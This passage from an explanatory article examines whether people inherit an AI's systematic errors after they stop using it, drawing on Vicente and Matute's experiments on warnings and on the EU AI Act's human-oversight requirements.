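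There is even less evidence on how long the bias lasts. No published study seems to have tested whether people still make an AI's systematic error days or weeks after they last used it. The student study ended by calling for a test after a "washout period", a stretch of time without the AI, and Glickman and Sharot also left the question open.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues took their data on how the effects of AI change over time from an experiment by Corbett and Tangen, who recruited 375 people who strongly believed some myth about psychology. Some discussed the myth with an AI that argued against it, some read a textbook refutation, and others talked to an AI about something neutral. Two months later, people in the first two groups still believed the myth less than those in the neutral group. A conversation with an AI can evidently have effects that last for months. But these people had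 heard explicit arguments for a true conclusion, while Vicente and Matute's participants saw unexplained labels that contradicted a rule they knew, so one effect could last much longer than the other.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of AI tools and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm. They propose measuring the "skilling effect", which is the average outcome when people have used the algorithm up to a certain decision and then lose it, minus the average outcome when people have never had it. The 2023 experiments and the student study make essentially this comparison.

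Even a trial that measured the skilling effect could miss an inherited bias if it looked only at overall accuracy. In the medical students' task, one clear sample in four was of the 40/60 kind. If it had been one in twenty, and the unaided error rates for each kind had stayed the same, the students who had used the AI would have made errors on 1.3% of all samples, and those who had not on about 2%. The first group would have looked better trained, while still getting a quarter of the 40/60 samples wrong.

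Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people use the algorithm throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. To detect inherited bias, researchers would also have to know which cases the algorithm gets wrong and count people's errors on those cases separately. To learn how long the bias lasts, they would have to keep testing people after they stop using the algorithm.

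## Human oversight and whether warnings help

Lawmakers often rely on people to catch an AI's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, credit scoring and asylum decisions. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

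These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the first date from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act's wording concerns people who rely on a system's output. Someone who has inherited an AI's bias makes the error without seeing any output, so awareness of automation bias does not directly address the problem, and stopping the system does not end it.

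### When the checker's errors overlap with the AI's

If an AI is wrong on 10% of cases and a human checker errs on 5% of cases, only 0.5% of cases end in an unnoticed error, provided the checker is no more likely to err on the cases the AI gets wrong than on the others. A checker who errs on every case the AI gets wrong will let all 10% through, however well they judge the rest.

Automation bias can lead people to repeat an AI's errors while its advice is on screen. With inheritance, they can continue to make those errors when they later check cases without the AI. In the second 2023 experiment, people who had used Vicente and Matute's simulated AI later misclassified 18% of the 40/60 samples when working unaided, compared with 5% for people who had never seen the AI's labels.

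Suppose a hospital switches off a faulty AI and asks someone to re-examine 100 cases of the kind it got wrong. At these rates, a checker who had never used the AI would misjudge about 5 of them, and one who had used it would misjudge about 18. These figures are calculated from a simplified task, so they don't forecast results in any real hospital. The result would also depend heavily on who did the checking, because the errors were concentrated in some participants.

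A second checker would help. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 requires two people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. In the hospital example, two checkers who had previously used the AI but now decided separately without it would both misjudge about 3 of the 100 cases. If one of them had never used the AI, they would both misjudge about 1. But people who confirm an identification can see the system's answer, and at the 35% error rate participants had with the labels on screen, both checkers would be wrong on about 12 cases.

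Organisations that use a high-risk system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. Competent overseers may still make the same errors as the AI. In the third 2023 experiment, even a full phase of unaided practice did not protect people from the AI's errors once its labels appeared.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it is rarely possible to prove automation bias from a single decision, and that for many decisions nobody knows the unbiased answer. An inherited error would be even harder to trace, because the person who made it was no longer using the AI.

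### The loop through training data

Helena Matute told Scientific American that she was very worried about the start of a loop that would be "very difficult to get out of", in which people pass one AI's bias on to the next through the records of their decisions. Developers who wanted clean data might keep only the decisions that people made without AI help. But if people inherit biases, some of those decisions also carry the old system's errors.

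How much of the bias would survive one pass through this loop depends on how many people make the error. In each of the 2023 experiments, fewer than half of the answers to the 40/60 samples were wrong, so an AI that learned the most common human answer for each kind of sample would classify those samples correctly. But on the ambiguous samples, people who had started with the AI gave answers that matched its bias 58% of the time in the second experiment and 74% in the third. The new AI would learn to call those samples "mostly dark" and would have a milder form of the original bias.

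Other AI systems could pass on more of the bias that people inherit. An AI that produces a risk score instead of a yes-or-no answer could reflect wrong decisions in its training data even if they were a minority. An AI trained on only a few people's records might happen to learn from those who had inherited the most bias. Some systems also exaggerate the biases they learn, as the University College London network did with people's slight tendency to judge faces as sad.

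The AI Act addresses one version of the loop. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. That wording does not cover a new system trained from scratch on old records, although the Act has separate rules on the quality of training data.

### Three experiments on warnings

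The simplest way to make overseers aware of automation bias is to tell them about it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that suppliers will treat the Act's requirement as only a duty to provide a notice. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people handle AI errors and found that such general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those studies, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they responded to its diagnostic advice.

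Those studies dealt with advice that people were looking at. In three experiments published in April 2026, Vicente and Matute tested whether a warning could also keep people from inheriting an AI's bias. They used the same task and two phases as the second 2023 experiment.

The first experiment, with 175 students, compared two ways of stating the same fact. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. (The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded.)

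The second experiment, with 198 online volunteers, tested a general warning. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The AI now mislabelled the 60/40 samples instead of the 40/60 ones.

The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new volunteers and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. The table gives the error rates on the samples that the AI got wrong. The rates for the second experiment are averages over two subgroups of equal size.

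| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1, told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1, told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1, given no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3, never any AI | 4% | 6% |

The third experiment also repeated the basic finding, with a bias in the opposite direction, towards seeing samples as mostly light. Unwarned people who had used the AI made significantly more errors when working without it than people who had never had it (p = 0.001).

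In the first experiment, people followed the AI's mistakes more often when they were false positives than when they were false negatives, perhaps because missing a disease seemed worse than raising a false alarm. The second and third experiments found no significant difference, so it remains unclear whether overseers are more alert to one type of error than the other.

### Did the warnings reduce inheritance?

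In the first experiment, the groups' error rates followed the order Vicente and Matute predicted, but most of the differences were statistically uncertain. The clearest difference was in the second half of the assisted phase, when the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group with no figure (p = 0.022). Once the AI was off, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.129).

The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly at any stage, so the experiment does not establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing an AI's errors helps more than stressing its accuracy. Knowing the error rate did not seem to be enough to stop people from following the AI's mistakes. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been wrong, the group given no figure made the most accurate estimate (22%), yet it had followed the wrong labels most often. This fits the 2023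 finding that many people noticed the AI's mistakes but were still influenced by them.

The researchers argue that the warning in their third experiment reduced inheritance of the AI's bias. Once the AI was off, unwarned people differed significantly from people who had never had it, while warned people did not (p = 0.485). But warned people did not differ significantly from unwarned people either, so these results do not show that the warning had an effect. The error rate was 6% for people who never had the AI, 15% for warned people and 24% for unwarned people. Because the warned group's rate is exactly halfway between the other two, there is no more reason to group warned people with those who never had the AI than with those who had it unwarned.

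The p-value of 0.485 is also corrected for a large number of comparisons. Without the correction, the same test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would suggest that warned people still made more errors than people who had never used the AI.

The second experiment provides better evidence that the warning helped. Across both phases, warned people made significantly fewer errors (p = 0.005), and the gap was about as large with the AI off as with it on. Vicente and Matute do not report a separate test for the unaided phase, but their published averages and standard deviations imply a p of about 0.002 for the difference between 14% errors with the warning and 28% without it. The third experiment found a nine-point difference in the same direction, which is borderline significant when tested alone. Together, the two experiments make it likely that the general warning reduced inherited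 errors, perhaps by a little under half, though they do not show that it eliminated them.

The evidence is less consistent for the assisted phase, the situation Article 14 mainly addresses. With the general warning, error rates were 13 percentage points lower in the second experiment but only 3 points lower in the third, and the 3-point difference was not significant. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that the warning did little in that phase and that stronger measures may be necessary. Participants also read the warning only minutes before the test. Seeing it every working day might weaken or strengthen its effect.

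The warnings did not significantly change people's answers on ambiguous samples either. In the first experiment, the group given no figure answered in line with the AI's bias 54% of the time, against 45% and 46% in the other two groups (p = 0.395). Since 54% is close to chance, there was little bias for a warning to remove. The second experiment was a better test, with rates of 66% without the warning and 59% with it (p = 0.276). A warning may help people classify the clearer samples correctly while leaving their dividing line between categories slightly out of place. However, the lower rate with the warning is consistent with a benefit, and the experiment may have been too small to confirm one.

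### Undue distrust and more specific warnings

Vicente and Matute caution that warnings can make people distrust an AI too much, even when it performs better than they do. They cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias. They therefore recommend that warnings match a system's accuracy.

Vicente and Matute's experiments could hardly have detected the harm done by undue distrust. Participants could classify the samples without help, so ignoring every label would barely have reduced their accuracy. A doctor who rejects good advice on a difficult scan may harm a patient, and would also miss the chance to learn from an accurate system. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias could lead overseers to overrule correct outputs, harming the organisation and the people whose cases it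 decides.

A more specific warning might partly avoid this drawback. The Act requires suppliers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but an overall figure can hide a systematic error, as the 83% accuracy of Vicente and Matute's simulated AI did. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tended to fail. In three kinds of task, this helped people detect the AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately.

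Vicente and Matute never told participants which samples to distrust, so their experiments do not show whether a specific warning like that would prevent people from inheriting the bias better than a general one. A supplier could give a specific warning only if it had already found the bias, and it may then be able to correct the system. People who have already used the system may still need to know which of their own judgements to recheck.
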